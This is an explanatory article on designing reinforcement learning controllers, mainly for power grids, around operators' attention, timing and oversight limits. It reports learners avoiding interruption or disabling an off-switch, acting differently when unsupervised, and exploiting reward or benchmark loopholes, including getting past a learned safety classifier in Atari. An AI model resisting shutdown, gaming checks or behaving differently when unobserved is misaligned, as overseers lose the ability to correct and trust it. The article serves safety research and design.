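# Designing safe reinforcement learning systems around the limits of their human operators

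## Learned controllers and the limits of the people who supervise them

Reinforcement learning produces control software by trial and error. Engineers write a scoring rule instead of specifying what the software should do in each situation. The software then acts, usually in a simulator, while an algorithm adjusts it to make actions that led to high scores more likely. The result is called a learned controller. Researchers are trying these controllers in power grids, vehicles, robots, process plants and hospitals. They usually plan for a human operator who watches the controller and can stop, correct or replace its actions.

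How much safety an operator adds depends on the operator's limits as well as on the software. People can attend to only so much at once, need time to work out what is going on, and watch a machine less closely the longer it runs without a mistake. A designer who ignores these limits may build a safeguard that does not work in practice.

### The running example: an overloaded power line

Every high-voltage line in an electricity transmission grid has a thermal limit. Current above the limit heats the conductor, which lengthens and sags until electricity may arc to a tree below. Protection equipment then disconnects the line. Its power shifts to neighbouring lines, which may also overload, and a chain of disconnections can end in a blackout. To prevent this, control room operators can switch lines in or out, rearrange the connections inside a substation, move production between power stations,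 or reduce wind and solar output.

*Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes a competition in which software had to run a simulated power grid. The simulation advanced in five-minute steps, and a line that stayed overloaded for too long, for example 15 minutes, disconnected automatically. At each step the software could choose among more than 70,000 switching actions and also adjust the output of power stations.

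Four terms describe what a learning algorithm does with such a problem. The *state* is the information available at a given step: the flow on each line, the production and consumption at each point of the grid, how long any line has been out of service. An *action* is one of the permitted changes, including doing nothing. The *reward* is a number that comes back after each action, low when operation is costly and very low after a blackout. The *policy* is the rule that picks an action for each state, and it is the policy that training changes. The aim is a policy that makes the sum of future rewards as large as possible, usually with later rewards counting for less:

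r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where γ lies between 0 and 1.

Because the sum includes future time steps, a switching action that relieves one line now but overloads another half an hour later should score badly.

One of the simplest learning algorithms keeps a table. Its entry Q(s, a) is the current estimate of the total reward that follows from taking action a in state s. After each step the algorithm compares that estimate with what has just happened and moves it part of the way:

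Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward from the step, s′ is the next state, and the maximum is taken over the actions a′ available in that state. The learning rate α sets how far the estimate moves. An algorithm that always took the action with the best current estimate might never find a better one, so with some small probability ε it takes a random action instead, which is called *exploration*. *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos, 2025) uses this scheme on a simulated grid, but to train an attacker that feeds false data to a controller. With thousands of actions and continuous measurements, a table quickly becomes too large, and a neural network replaces it.

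*A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller with no learned decision rule, which was entered in the 2026 edition of the competition. It proposes candidate actions by conventional optimisation, simulates each one ten minutes ahead and takes the best. It got through 189 of 208 test scenarios. The usual argument for learning is speed, because the heavy computation happens beforehand and the finished policy gives an answer almost at once. With either method, the operator still has to notice the scenarios that go wrong.

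### How a learned controller can act unsafely

A learned controller can go wrong because it gets credit only for what its scoring rule counts, and the rule may omit something that matters. In the 2026 grid competition, for example, the simulator attacks the grid by disconnecting lines, but it calls off an attack on any region where one of the attackable lines is already out of service. Krame Kadurha and colleagues therefore made their controller keep one such line switched off in each region, which prevents simulated attacks but would not protect a real grid from a storm. They chose this policy deliberately and explain openly that it depends on the benchmark's rule. But a learning algorithm can find the same kind of loophole without anyone intending it, and the controller's score will look excellent.

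Engineers can specify safety limits separately from the reward. In *RL2Grid* (2025), another benchmark for grid controllers, each overloaded line adds to a total that the controller has to keep down as a separate constraint. Such constraints help only with dangers that someone thought to list.

Exploration is a second cause. A random switching action is harmless in a simulator, but on a live grid it might start the cascade that the controller is supposed to prevent. Gu, Kshirsagar and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Human-Centered Safe Robot Reinforcement Learning Framework with Interactive Behaviors* that a robot that learns without a model of its surroundings cannot avoid a destructive action until it has tried that action or a similar one.

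The controller may also face situations unlike those in its training, because no simulator matches the real world exactly and measurements can be wrong. Tjhay and colleagues imitate measurement faults by altering the controller's inputs but not the simulated grid. One fifth of the random faults replace a reading with zero, and the rest multiply it by a random factor. Each fault lasts half an hour on average, during which the controller acts on incorrect information about the grid. An operator who looks at the same faulty readings may be misled too, and so may not provide an independent check.

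### Supervision in training and in operation

Mistakes are expected during training. The supervisor blocks or corrects many actions, and the policy can learn from each intervention. In a simulator, even a blackout does no real damage and simply provides data. The problem is the human labour involved, which Gu and colleagues judge to be prohibitive for complex real-world applications.

A controller's errors are hopefully rarer in operation than in training, but each can do real damage. The developers may have frozen the policy, but if they let the controller keep learning after deployment, some of the risks of training remain. The operator spends most of the time watching a system that is working, often alongside other duties, and has to step in at a moment nobody planned. People stay more alert when errors are frequent, so good supervision during the controller's training is weak evidence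 that supervision will be good in operation.

Grid software in use or under study still leaves the final decision to people. Tjhay and colleagues describe a dispatcher who checks the network every five minutes and receives a recommendation with its predicted effect and a level of confidence. The dispatcher can accept it, ask for an explanation or search for another action. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) discusses the GridOptions tool, which offers operators several plans for relieving congestion and works only under full human control. In the running example, the learned controller goes further than these tools by relieving the lines itself while the operator supervises.

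### The limits of the operator

Psychologists described the relevant human limits long before anyone put reinforcement learning in a control room.

Mica Endsley's *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* (1995) divides *situation awareness* into three levels: perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means, and foreseeing what comes next. In the control room, an operator with all three would see that a line is at 110 percent of its limit, realise that it has taken over the load of a failed line, and foresee which line will fail next. An operator may have the first level without the others. After the 2011 blackout in the American Southwest, in which an overload spread within minutes, investigators concluded that the power companies had lacked situational awareness, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Report on massive Southwestern blackout faults human element*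 (2012). Some of the companies had no information from neighbouring utilities about what was happening.

*Mental workload* is the share of a person's limited mental capacity that their current tasks take up. The usual measure is NASA-TLX, a questionnaire that Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland presented in *Development of NASA-TLX* (1988). After a task, people normally rate its mental demand, physical demand and time pressure, along with their own performance, effort and frustration. The ratings can show that one control-room design is more tiring than another, but because they are collected afterwards, they are a poor guide to whether the operator has a free moment right now.

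The *vigilance decrement* is the decline in people's ability to detect rare signals the longer they watch for them. Norman Mackworth measured it in *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), where people watched a pointer move round a dial and had to report its occasional double jumps. They missed more jumps after the first half hour than during it.

The *out-of-the-loop problem* is that people who have been watching automation instead of doing the task take over slowly or poorly. Endsley and Kiris studied it in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995). Marot and colleagues attribute the same problem among grid operators to "too much reliability", which leads operators to disengage from monitoring and then not know what or where the problem is when they suddenly have to intervene.

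*Automation bias*, a term that Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka brought into use in *Human Decision Makers and Automated Decision Aids* (1996), is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation without checking it enough. *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024) reports eye-tracking data from 17 participants in a simulated process plant, some of whom received recommendations from a reinforcement learning system. During the critical alarm, participants with this support looked more at the recommendation than at the written procedure they could have checked it against. This suggests only tentatively how automation bias might arise with a learned controller, because the sample was small and looking at a recommendation does not mean following it.

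These limits place conflicting demands on a designer. A controller that rarely needs the operator leaves them bored and unaware of what the system is doing. If it calls constantly, it uses up attention that the operator will need in a real emergency, and the operator may start accepting its messages without checking them.

### The timing condition

All of this comes down to a race against a clock. An operator can prevent a given harm only if

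time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to act < time before harm.

Suppose a line becomes overloaded just after the five-minute display has refreshed, and will disconnect after 15 minutes. The operator may need five minutes to notice, because the overload does not appear until the next refresh. If finding the cause takes four minutes, choosing a remedy three, and switching one, the total is 13 minutes, and the operator finishes with two minutes to spare. If the remedy is instead a request to a neighbouring control room that takes ten minutes to carry out, the total is 22 minutes, and the line disconnects before the remedy is complete.

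The invented figures are close to a real case. On 28 September 2003 nearly all of Italy lost power. UCTE, the association of European grid operators, describes the sequence in its *Final Report of the Investigation Committee on the 28 September 2003 Blackout* (2004). At 03:01 a heavily loaded Swiss line arced to a tree and disconnected. A second Swiss line took over much of its load and ran at about 110 percent of its nominal capacity. The investigators calculated that it could do this for about 15 minutes, but the Swiss operators did not know of that limit. They tried to reconnect the first line at 03:08 and failed. At 03:11 the Swiss coordination centre telephoned Rome and asked for a cut of 300 megawatts in Italian imports, which was complete at 03:21. It had taken ten minutes to notice the problem, understand it and decide what to do, and another ten to act, so the whole response took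 about five minutes longer than the line could stand.

The second line held until 03:25, so the operators had a few minutes more than calculated. The extra time did not help because their remedy was too small, and the line was still overloaded when it, too, arced to a tree. About 12 seconds later Italy was cut off from the European network, and its system collapsed two and a half minutes after that. UCTE found that the right remedy was to shut down the pumps of Italian storage plants, which were drawing about 3,500 megawatts. The timing condition is therefore necessary but not sufficient, because the operator must also choose the right remedy. In Endsley's terms, the Swiss operators had the first level of situation awareness but lacked part of the other two. UCTE records that the Swiss coordination centre had one operator on shift that night.

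For their competition, Marot and colleagues set the ideal warning time at 35 minutes before a failure, which would give an operator enough time to study the problem and make an informed decision. An alarm in the last ten minutes scored nothing because it came too late for that. If a line will disconnect after 15 minutes of overload and immediately start a cascade, a warning given once the overload begins is useful only in the first five minutes. The ideal time is 20 minutes before the overload begins, so the controller would have to predict trouble as well as detect it. Some overloads allow no time at all; the simulator that Krame Kadurha and colleagues describe disconnects a line immediately once its loading passes a second, higher threshold.

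In the blackout of Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025, operators had two seconds to respond. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), from the current association of European grid operators, traces the blackout to a rapid rise in voltage that disconnected one group of generators after another. The third major loss came at 12:33:17, and at 12:33:19 the peninsula fell out of step with the rest of the continental grid. Even at one second per step, an operator would have needed four seconds for the four steps, twice the time available. People sometimes act within two seconds when the response is already prepared, as when a driver brakes for the car in front, but nobody diagnoses a national voltage problem that fast. Spanish operators had shunt reactors, which lower the voltage. About 58 percent of the reactors' capacity was connected at 12:32, and there was no time to connect the rest manually.

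Two further details complicate the argument for automation. Marked swings in voltage had begun at 10:30, two hours earlier, so the time available to respond depends on when one starts counting, and people may be able to take measures early that they could not take in the final moments. The automatic defences that disconnect customers to save the grid also activated, but they could not stop the collapse because the problem was too much voltage.

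### How researchers have described the human's role

Two publications show how the field of reinforcement learning came to include the human, and how workload stayed at the edge of the picture.

Gu and colleagues propose a three-stage framework for robots that share a space with people. In safe exploration, the robot learns about its surroundings without doing damage. In safety value alignment, it learns to act in line with human intentions, and in safe collaboration, it works with people towards a common goal. Gu and colleagues compare these stages to a person's dealings with parents in infancy, then with teachers, then with colleagues. At every stage, the person should be able to correct and question the robot, and the robot should be able to query the person and explain itself. They list four open problems: robustness to people who give wrong or malicious signals, efficient use of data,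 transparent interfaces, and adaptation to unfamiliar environments.

So the human appears mainly as a source of knowledge whose time is limited. Gu and colleagues hope that two-way exchange will reduce the hours of human time that safe exploration takes, but hours are a bad measure of workload. Ten questions spread over a quiet afternoon are a different burden from ten questions in the minute after an alarm. The framework leaves out the operator's attention and how it declines over long periods of monitoring. It allows for the possibility that people may give a wrong safety signal, but does not address whether they do so more often when overloaded. A robot that queries, explains and signals its hesitation also gives the operator more messages to read.

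Retzlaff, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* that reinforcement learning always has humans in the loop, even when the finished controller runs by itself. They divide the human's part into four phases: development, learning, evaluation and deployment. Specialists define the problem, experts in the field of application teach the controller and help judge whether it is ready, and end users interact with it once it is deployed. The survey focuses on explanation, and it addresses the operator's situation much more closely than the robot framework does. Explanations in deployment should be quick, simple and unobtrusive. In a self-driving car, an explanation that arrives several seconds late describes an action in which the user should already have intervened. Retzlaff and colleagues propose a warning light that shows when the controller is uncertain, and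 they want the controller to ask for help only when necessary.

They also name cognitive load as something to measure, but for the evaluation phase they suggest measuring the size of an explanation and the overlap between its parts. These measures can't show whether an operator is able to absorb the explanation at the time, since the same compact explanation may be easy to take in on a calm night and useless in the middle of forty alarms. They want the controller to ask for help sparingly because too much dependence on people would make it less autonomous and less practical. This reasoning doesn't account for what the operator is doing when a request arrives.

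### Three levers and four views

A designer can adjust three things to help meet the timing condition. Better *displays* can shorten the time an operator needs to notice and understand a problem, though designers will have to measure takeover times to find out by how much. The *frequency of requests* determines how often the controller draws on the operator's attention, and well-timed requests let the operator start responding earlier. *Layered safeguards* can act in the operator's place or keep the system safe until the operator can catch up.

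Engineers and researchers disagree about how much to rely on each safeguard. Some hold that a person must be able to stop the controller or take over from it at any moment, whatever other protections exist. Others would leave fast decisions to an automatic layer, such as a shield, which checks each proposed action and blocks or changes any that would break a stated safety condition. Those who see the operator's attention as the scarce resource want the controller to ask for help sparingly and at the right time, perhaps by using an attention budget, a number that falls with each request and recovers over time. The most sceptical think human oversight cannot be relied on as a safety layer at all, so the system must be safe enough without it.

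## The view that a person must be able to stop or take over at any moment

Engineers and regulators who insist on a human veto accept automatic protections but want a person to be able to override them. In some designs based on this view, the controller acts unless the operator steps in, while in others it proposes an action and waits for permission.

### The argument for a human veto

The argument for this view begins with the fact that safety rules cover only the dangers somebody thought to list. Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) point out in *AI Safety Gridworlds* that a controller that copes badly with difficult conditions earns less reward, so training tends to correct the weakness. But if the reward itself omits a rule, training does not correct the omission, because a controller that followed the rule would score no better. Someone who knows what the reward was supposed to measure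 has to notice the omission.

People can often recognise a danger that no rule covers. An operator who knows that a repair crew is working on a line will refuse to switch it back on, whether or not anyone told the controller about repair crews. In *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) apply this argument to critical infrastructure in general. They argue that software learns from past data to handle ordinary variation, while the worst crises combine failures in ways nobody modelled. The software may then do nothing, repeat an earlier response or behave erratically. They think people are better at interpreting unfamiliar situations and judging what matters in them, though they concede that stress and information overload lead to misjudgements. They cite research on crisis management but do not compare operators with controllers on the same novel events. In the Italian blackout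 of 2003, the operators missed a hazard that the investigators could calculate.

The last part of the argument concerns responsibility. Sharma and Pursiainen warn that when an autonomous system makes the decisions, it becomes unclear how responsibility is divided among its designers, its operators and the owners of the infrastructure. A person with the authority to stop the system can answer for the outcome, but holding them responsible is fair only if they had a real chance to intervene. Without that chance, they can be blamed for failures, but their authority doesn't make the system safer.

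### An early test: block, imitate, withdraw

Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, tried to train controllers without a single catastrophe. They defined a catastrophe as any action that the human supervisor considers unacceptable under all circumstances, even at the start of training. For example, a self-driving car may drive very slowly while it learns, but it may not hit a pedestrian.

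At first, a person watches every step. The controller proposes an action, and the person allows or blocks it. If the person blocks it, a safe action replaces it and the controller receives a penalty instead of the normal reward. The computer records each situation, the proposed action and the person's decision. Saunders and colleagues use these records to train a classifier, the Blocker, to predict whether the person would have blocked a given action. They set its threshold low to catch the dangerous actions, accepting that it would also block some harmless ones. The person then withdraws, and the Blocker takes over checking the controller's actions.

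Two of the researchers acted as supervisor in three Atari games, which they slowed down so they could keep up. After about four and a half hours, the Blocker took over for 12 to 24 hours at normal speed. Atari games contain no real catastrophes, so the team chose an outcome to forbid in each.

| Game | Forbidden outcome | Result with the Blocker |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | Moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen | No catastrophes |
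| Space Invaders | Shooting one's own defensive barriers | No catastrophes |
| Road Runner | Losing a life on the first level | 1 death per 10,000 frames, against 50 without supervision |

Unsupervised controllers caused more than ten thousand catastrophes in every game, so the improvement is large. But the researchers chose only catastrophes that a last-moment correction can avert, so the supervisor needed no skill at the game. Grid failures are often harder to avert, because a line may overload an hour after the decision that led to it.

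The Road Runner result in the table came from a second attempt. In that game a controller can raise its score by dying at the right time, because it then repeats part of the first level, where points are easier to earn. The first Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this. After 16 million frames the controller found another way. It ran along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited there for the coyote that chases it. The Blocker presumably allowed this because the position looked different from the others, and the death rate rose almost to the unsupervised level. The researchers rechecked the 20,000 frames of training data and found mistakes in the labels. After twenty minutes of corrections and a new round of training, the death rate fell by a factor of 20. The supervisors had made these mistakes even though they designed the experiment themselves and watched for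 only a few hours.

Saunders and colleagues also tested whether penalties alone could prevent catastrophes, without anyone blocking actions. The catastrophes became rarer but never stopped. In Pong, once the controller had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, it rarely received the penalty, and further training gradually overwrote what it had learned. Long after it had mastered the game, the probability that it would choose a forbidden action still rose at times to 0.3. This supports keeping a safeguard in place after training seems to have succeeded, at least while the controller goes on learning. When the researchers switched learning off and made the controller always take the action it gave the highest probability, it stopped attempting catastrophic actions.

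They also estimated how much human time the scheme would need on harder problems:

time = t × ρ × N

Here t is the time a person takes to judge one step, N is the number of catastrophes the classifier needs as examples, and ρ is the number of steps per catastrophe. In Pong these were 0.8 seconds, 120 examples and 166 steps, which gives about four and a half hours. Once the controller had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, ρ rose to around 100,000. If the controller had been that careful from the start, collecting the 120 examples would have taken 110 days of continuous watching. The estimate for *Montezuma's Revenge*, which has dangerous ledges in many different rooms, was at least a year. Saunders and colleagues concluded that their version of the scheme would not scale.

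The formula implies that the safer a controller is, the longer a person has to watch it to collect enough examples of danger. Suppose a grid controller proposes one dangerous action in every 10,000 steps, and the classifier again needs 120 examples. At five minutes a step, collecting them would take more than eleven years of live operation. A simulator would remove the wait, but a person would still have to judge 1.2 million proposals.

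### Taking over from a robot in training

Nine years after the experiment with Atari games, people still intervene in robot training, but their corrections usually go straight into the controller's training data, with no separate classifier. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, an October 2026 survey by Luo, Bai and colleagues, describes people taking over when a robot errs as ordinary practice. It also says that every trial on a real robot takes time and supervision, wears the robot and requires work to reset the scene.

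Stranghöner, Hartmann and colleagues (2025), in *SHaRe-RL*, trained a robot arm to plug together industrial connectors with a clearance of 0.2 to 0.4 millimetres. The operator first demonstrated the task 20 times, and could then take control at any time during training by holding down a button and steering the arm with a six-axis joystick. After three hours of training, the robot succeeded in all 20 test attempts, taking 3.5 seconds on average, a second less than a human expert using the joystick. Without the interventions, it succeeded in 45 percent of attempts. HIL-SERL, an earlier method that also uses interventions but has the robot learn the whole task without breaking it into steps, reached 65 percent. Twenty attempts is a small test, since a robot that fails one time in ten would still have about a one-in-eight chance of succeeding in all of them.

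The operator's share of control fell to zero by the end of training, but Stranghöner and colleagues still name the amount of human supervision as a key remaining problem for complex tasks. An automatic limit also helped the operator prevent damage by cutting the permitted force from 30 newtons in free movement to 5 newtons on contact.

In *PAKT* (Johannsmeier and Narang, 2026), the operator uses a handheld switch to pause the policy, then pushes the arm by hand. On four assembly tasks, including the insertion of computer memory, this system needed 62 to 86 percent fewer interventions than HIL-SERL and succeeded in 98 to 100 percent of test attempts. Some of the reduction came from smoother motion control. With the same motion control, guiding the arm by hand needed 34 to 64 percent fewer interventions than steering it with a joystick. All the figures come from one trained operator who knew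 which method was in use, and only the memory task was repeated.

An operator who intervenes less often may be watching just as much, because the only way to know when to press the button is to keep looking. Neither experiment measured the operator's workload, and Johannsmeier and Narang acknowledge that doing so would require a study with several operators.

They call the robot's switch a "dead-man", but it works the opposite way from a train's, which applies the brakes when the driver lets go. Holding the robot's switch pauses the policy, and letting go allows it to run. The button in SHaRe-RL works the same way as the robot's, so in both systems the controller can keep running when the operator stops paying attention.

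Johannsmeier and Narang also drove the arm onto a hard surface with an instruction to stop once the force exceeded 10 newtons, and had the computer check the force ten times a second. The force still peaked at 22.5 newtons with their own motion control, which shows how quickly a collision develops. A person would react more slowly than the computer, so a takeover button cannot limit the force of an impact, although it can correct a robot's course.

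### Why a learner may come to avoid being stopped

If a controller keeps learning while people interrupt it, the interruptions can distort what it learns. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, someone shuts the robot down and carries it inside, so it earns nothing. Going out is worth only 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay indoors, although its owners consider the boxes outside more important. This happens because the algorithm counts the interruptions as part of the task. If the robot could disable its own off-switch, it might learn to do so for the same reason.

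Orseau and Armstrong call a learner *safely interruptible* if, despite repeated interruptions, it ends up choosing the actions that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again. Whether a learner has this property can depend on a detail of its update rule. Q-learning, the table-based algorithm described earlier, values the next state by the best action available there. A close relative called Sarsa uses the action that actually comes next:

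Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

If an operator forces the controller to take a poor next action, a′, Sarsa uses that action's low value to update its estimate for the previous action. Q-learning uses the highest value among the possible next actions instead, so the poor forced action lowers only its own estimate.

Orseau and Armstrong prove the point with a small example. A learner can stay where it is and earn 0.9 per step, or move to a second state and earn 1 per step. In the second state a supervisor can force it to take an action that earns nothing. With γ = 0.5, the totals without interruptions are:

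- staying: 0.9 + 0.45 + 0.225 + … = 1.8
- moving: 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2

If the operator interrupts at least half the time, moving is worth at most 1 + 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.125 + … = 1.75, even if only the first interruption counts. Sarsa therefore learns to stay where nobody can interrupt it, while Q-learning still learns that moving is better. The engineer can fix Sarsa by having it compute the update with an action drawn from its own policy, even when the operator has forced a different one.

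The proofs require the stop signal to fail some of the time at first, so that the learner gets enough uninterrupted experience to explore. Its reliability then rises towards certainty as learning goes on. Early failures are hard to accept in an emergency button. The proofs for Q-learning and the repaired Sarsa also assume that the learner can get from any state to any other, which on a real grid would include recovering from a blackout.

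Leike and colleagues tested whether neural networks would learn to avoid interruption in a simple grid of squares. To reach its goal, the software had to pass through a corridor where, half the time, an interruption held it in place until the end of the episode. It could disable the interruption by taking a detour to press a button. A2C, an algorithm that adjusts its policy directly, learned to press the button. Rainbow, which builds on Q-learning, did not. The researchers got this result only after changing their code so that Rainbow learned from the action it actually took during an interruption, not the one it had proposed. A team that records the wrong action in its training data could therefore train software to avoid interruption without noticing.

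Safe interruptibility also fits poorly with the robot training described above. Orseau and Armstrong assume that the reward is already correct, so the system should not learn from interruptions. In robot training, and in the scheme of Saunders and colleagues, the person intervenes because the controller is doing something wrong, and the controller should learn from the intervention. A designer has to decide which kind of interruption a button press represents. If an operator stops a grid controller to let a repair crew work, the controller should not conclude that its last switching action was a mistake, but it should conclude this if the operator stopped it because that action was dangerous.

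### What the person needs in order to oversee

A working stop button is only part of what an overseer needs. Ditz, Lazar and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Human Oversight of AI*, summarise four conditions for effective oversight that Sterz and colleagues had proposed:

- *Knowledge of the system.* The overseer understands the system well enough to detect failures and foresee what an intervention will do.
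- *Power to intervene.* The overseer's actions can really change what the system does.
- *Self-control.* The overseer is in command of their own actions, which fatigue, intoxication or threats can undermine.
- *Fitting intentions.* The overseer wants to do the job properly. Sabotage violates this condition, and poor working conditions can erode it.

The Swiss operators of 2003 did not meet the first two conditions, because they did not know their second line's time limit and could not cut Italian imports themselves. Ditz and colleagues add that an attacker can target each condition. An attacker who falsifies the measurements on the operator's screen deprives the operator of the necessary knowledge, and one who bribes or threatens the operator can defeat the other safeguards without tampering with the software.

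This list has no separate condition for sustained attention. It covers fatigue under self-control and loss of motivation under intentions, but the vigilance decrement may also affect a rested and willing person who understands the system. An overseer could meet all four conditions at the start of a shift and still fail to notice an important event later.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union has turned a version of this view into law. Article 14 of its 2024 AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. A learned controller that protects an electricity network would probably count as high-risk, because the Act puts safety components used in supplying electricity in that category.

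As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the design must enable the overseer to:

- understand the system's capacities and limits and detect anomalies
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override its output
- intervene, or halt it in a safe state with a stop button or a similar procedure

Article 14 also requires that the overseer be able to remain aware of automation bias, especially when the system gives recommendations for a person to decide on. This is a modest demand, because a provider could meet it with a warning in the training course, and awareness of a bias does not necessarily stop people from acting on it.

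Sharma and Pursiainen, who are sympathetic to the Act, note that it does not prohibit fully automated operation. They propose reserving the human veto for decisions with serious consequences and allowing full automation where people are too slow, such as when balancing load within milliseconds.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to take effect for systems such as grid controllers in August 2026, but the EU postponed them in July (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists by purpose, including electricity supply, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates.

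### Confirming every action on the grid

The strictest form of the view gives the controller no power to act alone. In *Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control*, Fuxjäger, Kozak and colleagues (2023) took a controller they had trained to run a simulated grid by itself and turned it into an assistant. When monitoring software predicts that a line will exceed its thermal limit, the assistant searches for remedies and shows the operator a ranked list. The operator can test each remedy in a simulation, and an action goes to the grid only after the operator confirms it. Fuxjäger and colleagues chose this arrangement to preserve human control and accountability.

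The assistant produces its list in less than three seconds. The operator in the running example has 15 minutes from the start of the overload, so almost all of that time remains for noticing, testing and deciding. The assistant may also shorten the search for a remedy. However, its developers measured congestion and switching in simulation. They did not measure how long operators take to choose or how often they spot a bad suggestion.

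A suggested action can do harm if the forecast behind it is wrong. Fuxjäger and colleagues planned switching actions for one forecast and then tested them under different wind. More than three quarters of the actions still reduced congestion, but a small share made the overload much worse than doing nothing. Requiring an operator's confirmation is meant to catch such actions, but if the operator tests them with the same mistaken forecast, they will look good in that test too.

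Requiring confirmation also means that the assistant does nothing while the operator is distracted, whereas a controller with a takeover button carries on. On a grid, doing nothing can be just as dangerous, because an overloaded line will disconnect even if the operator hasn't read the assistant's list.

### The cost in attention

People who hold this view accept that someone has to keep watching. Staffing one monitoring post around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or more than four people working 40 hours each. If they relieved one another every half hour because of the vigilance decrement, the decline in attention over a long watch, each shift would need at least two people. Critics doubt that even this would make monitoring reliable.

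Saunders and colleagues suggested that the supervisor could rest while the controller is far from danger and return when the controller approaches something new. They recognised that whatever decides when to call the supervisor must then never miss a new kind of catastrophe. Researchers who want controllers to ask for help sparingly have developed this idea.

Another risk of watching only part of the time is that a controller that is still learning may learn to behave differently when the operator is away. Leike and colleagues built a test in which a shortcut was penalized only when a supervisor was present, and the software could observe whether one was. Two learning algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, both learned to take the shortcut whenever the supervisor was absent. Anyone who supervises a learning controller intermittently would therefore have to make sure its inputs don't reveal when the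 operator is away.

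## The view that an automatic safety layer must take the fast decisions

Engineers who place an automatic layer between the learned controller and the equipment argue that some dangers develop too fast for even the most alert operator to veto an action in time. They want software to check every action and people to make the slower decisions.

### A vehicle that has to stop

Suppose an automated vehicle travels at 10 m/s, or 36 km/h, and can brake at 5 m/s². Once the brakes are on, it needs

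v² / 2a = 10² / (2 × 5) = 10 metres

to stop. It also covers some distance before the brakes come on. If software takes 0.1 seconds to detect an obstacle and brake, this adds 1 metre, for a total of 11. If a supervising person takes 2 seconds, a plausible but assumed figure, it adds 20 metres, for a total of 30.

With an obstacle 15 metres ahead, the software stops the vehicle 4 metres short of it. If the person is in control instead, the vehicle hits the obstacle at full speed before they touch the brake. Even someone who reacts in half the time needs 20 metres to stop.

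Reacting quickly is not enough either, because the vehicle will hit an obstacle that appears 5 metres ahead whatever the software does. At 20 m/s the braking distance quadruples to 40 metres, while the distance covered during the delay only doubles, so slowing down early matters more at higher speeds. The automatic layer therefore has to check before each action whether it will still be possible to avoid harm afterwards.

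### Shields built from a formal specification

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) introduced the shield to reinforcement learning. To build a shield, an engineer writes a *specification*, which states what must never happen, and an *abstraction*, a simplified model of all the ways the environment may respond to an action.

Their example is a hot-water tank that holds up to 100 litres. While the inlet valve is open, between 1 and 2 litres flow in each second, and between 0 and 1 litre flows out. The tank must never overflow or run dry. To limit wear, the valve must also keep each setting for at least three seconds. Alshiekh and colleagues write these rules in temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events, in which G means "always" and X means "one step later":

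G(level > 0) ∧ G(level < 100) ∧ G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close))

The last part requires a valve that has just closed to stay closed for two more seconds. A similar rule covers opening.

An algorithm then treats the problem as a game. The surroundings determine the next water level, within the limits of the abstraction, and the controller sets the valve. The controller loses if it ever breaks the specification. The algorithm finds the *winning region*, which contains every situation from which the controller can avoid losing whatever the surroundings do. The shield allows an action only if it is certain to keep the system in this region.

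For the tank, the game has 602 states, and the resulting shield prevents the valve from opening when the level is above 93 litres. Once open, the valve could let in 2 litres a second for three seconds while nothing flows out. Starting from 93 litres, the level reaches 99 at most, but from 94 it could reach the forbidden 100. The shield also keeps a reserve of 4 litres, because the tank could lose 3 litres before a closed valve may open again.

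The shield can give the controller a list of safe actions to choose from, or it can check the action the controller chooses and replace it if it is unsafe. The second arrangement works even with a policy that no longer learns. But a controller trained this way may keep proposing unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay in place after training.

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the controller and shield together never break the specification and always have at least one action available. They also prove that the shield blocks an action only if it could lead to a violation in some environment that fits the abstraction and everything observed so far. Both results hold for any learning algorithm, so nobody has to understand the neural network to rely on them.

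The shield guarantees safety only while the real tank behaves as its abstract model allows. A leak of 5 litres a second, for example, would violate the model. The algorithm that builds the shield only has to guarantee safety in surroundings that fit the model, so it counts every violation as a win for the controller. A shield built this way therefore permits every action from the moment it detects a contradiction between the model and the real tank. An engineer would have to add an alarm or an emergency stop for this case.

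### Filters that choose the nearest safe action

Steering and braking come in degrees, so a safety layer can adjust an action slightly without replacing it altogether. Many filters of this kind use a *control barrier function*, written h(x), which measures the safety margin in state x. It is positive inside the safe region, zero at the edge and negative outside. At every step, the filter chooses the action u that minimises

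‖u_c − u‖², subject to h(f(x, u)) − h(x) ≥ −α h(x)

The symbols mean the following:

- x is the current state, such as the vehicle's position and speed.
- u_c is the action that the controller proposes, and u is the one that the filter passes on.
- ‖u_c − u‖² is the squared distance between the two actions.
- f(x, u) is the predicted state one step later.
- α, a number above 0 and at most 1, is the largest share of the remaining margin that one step may use up.

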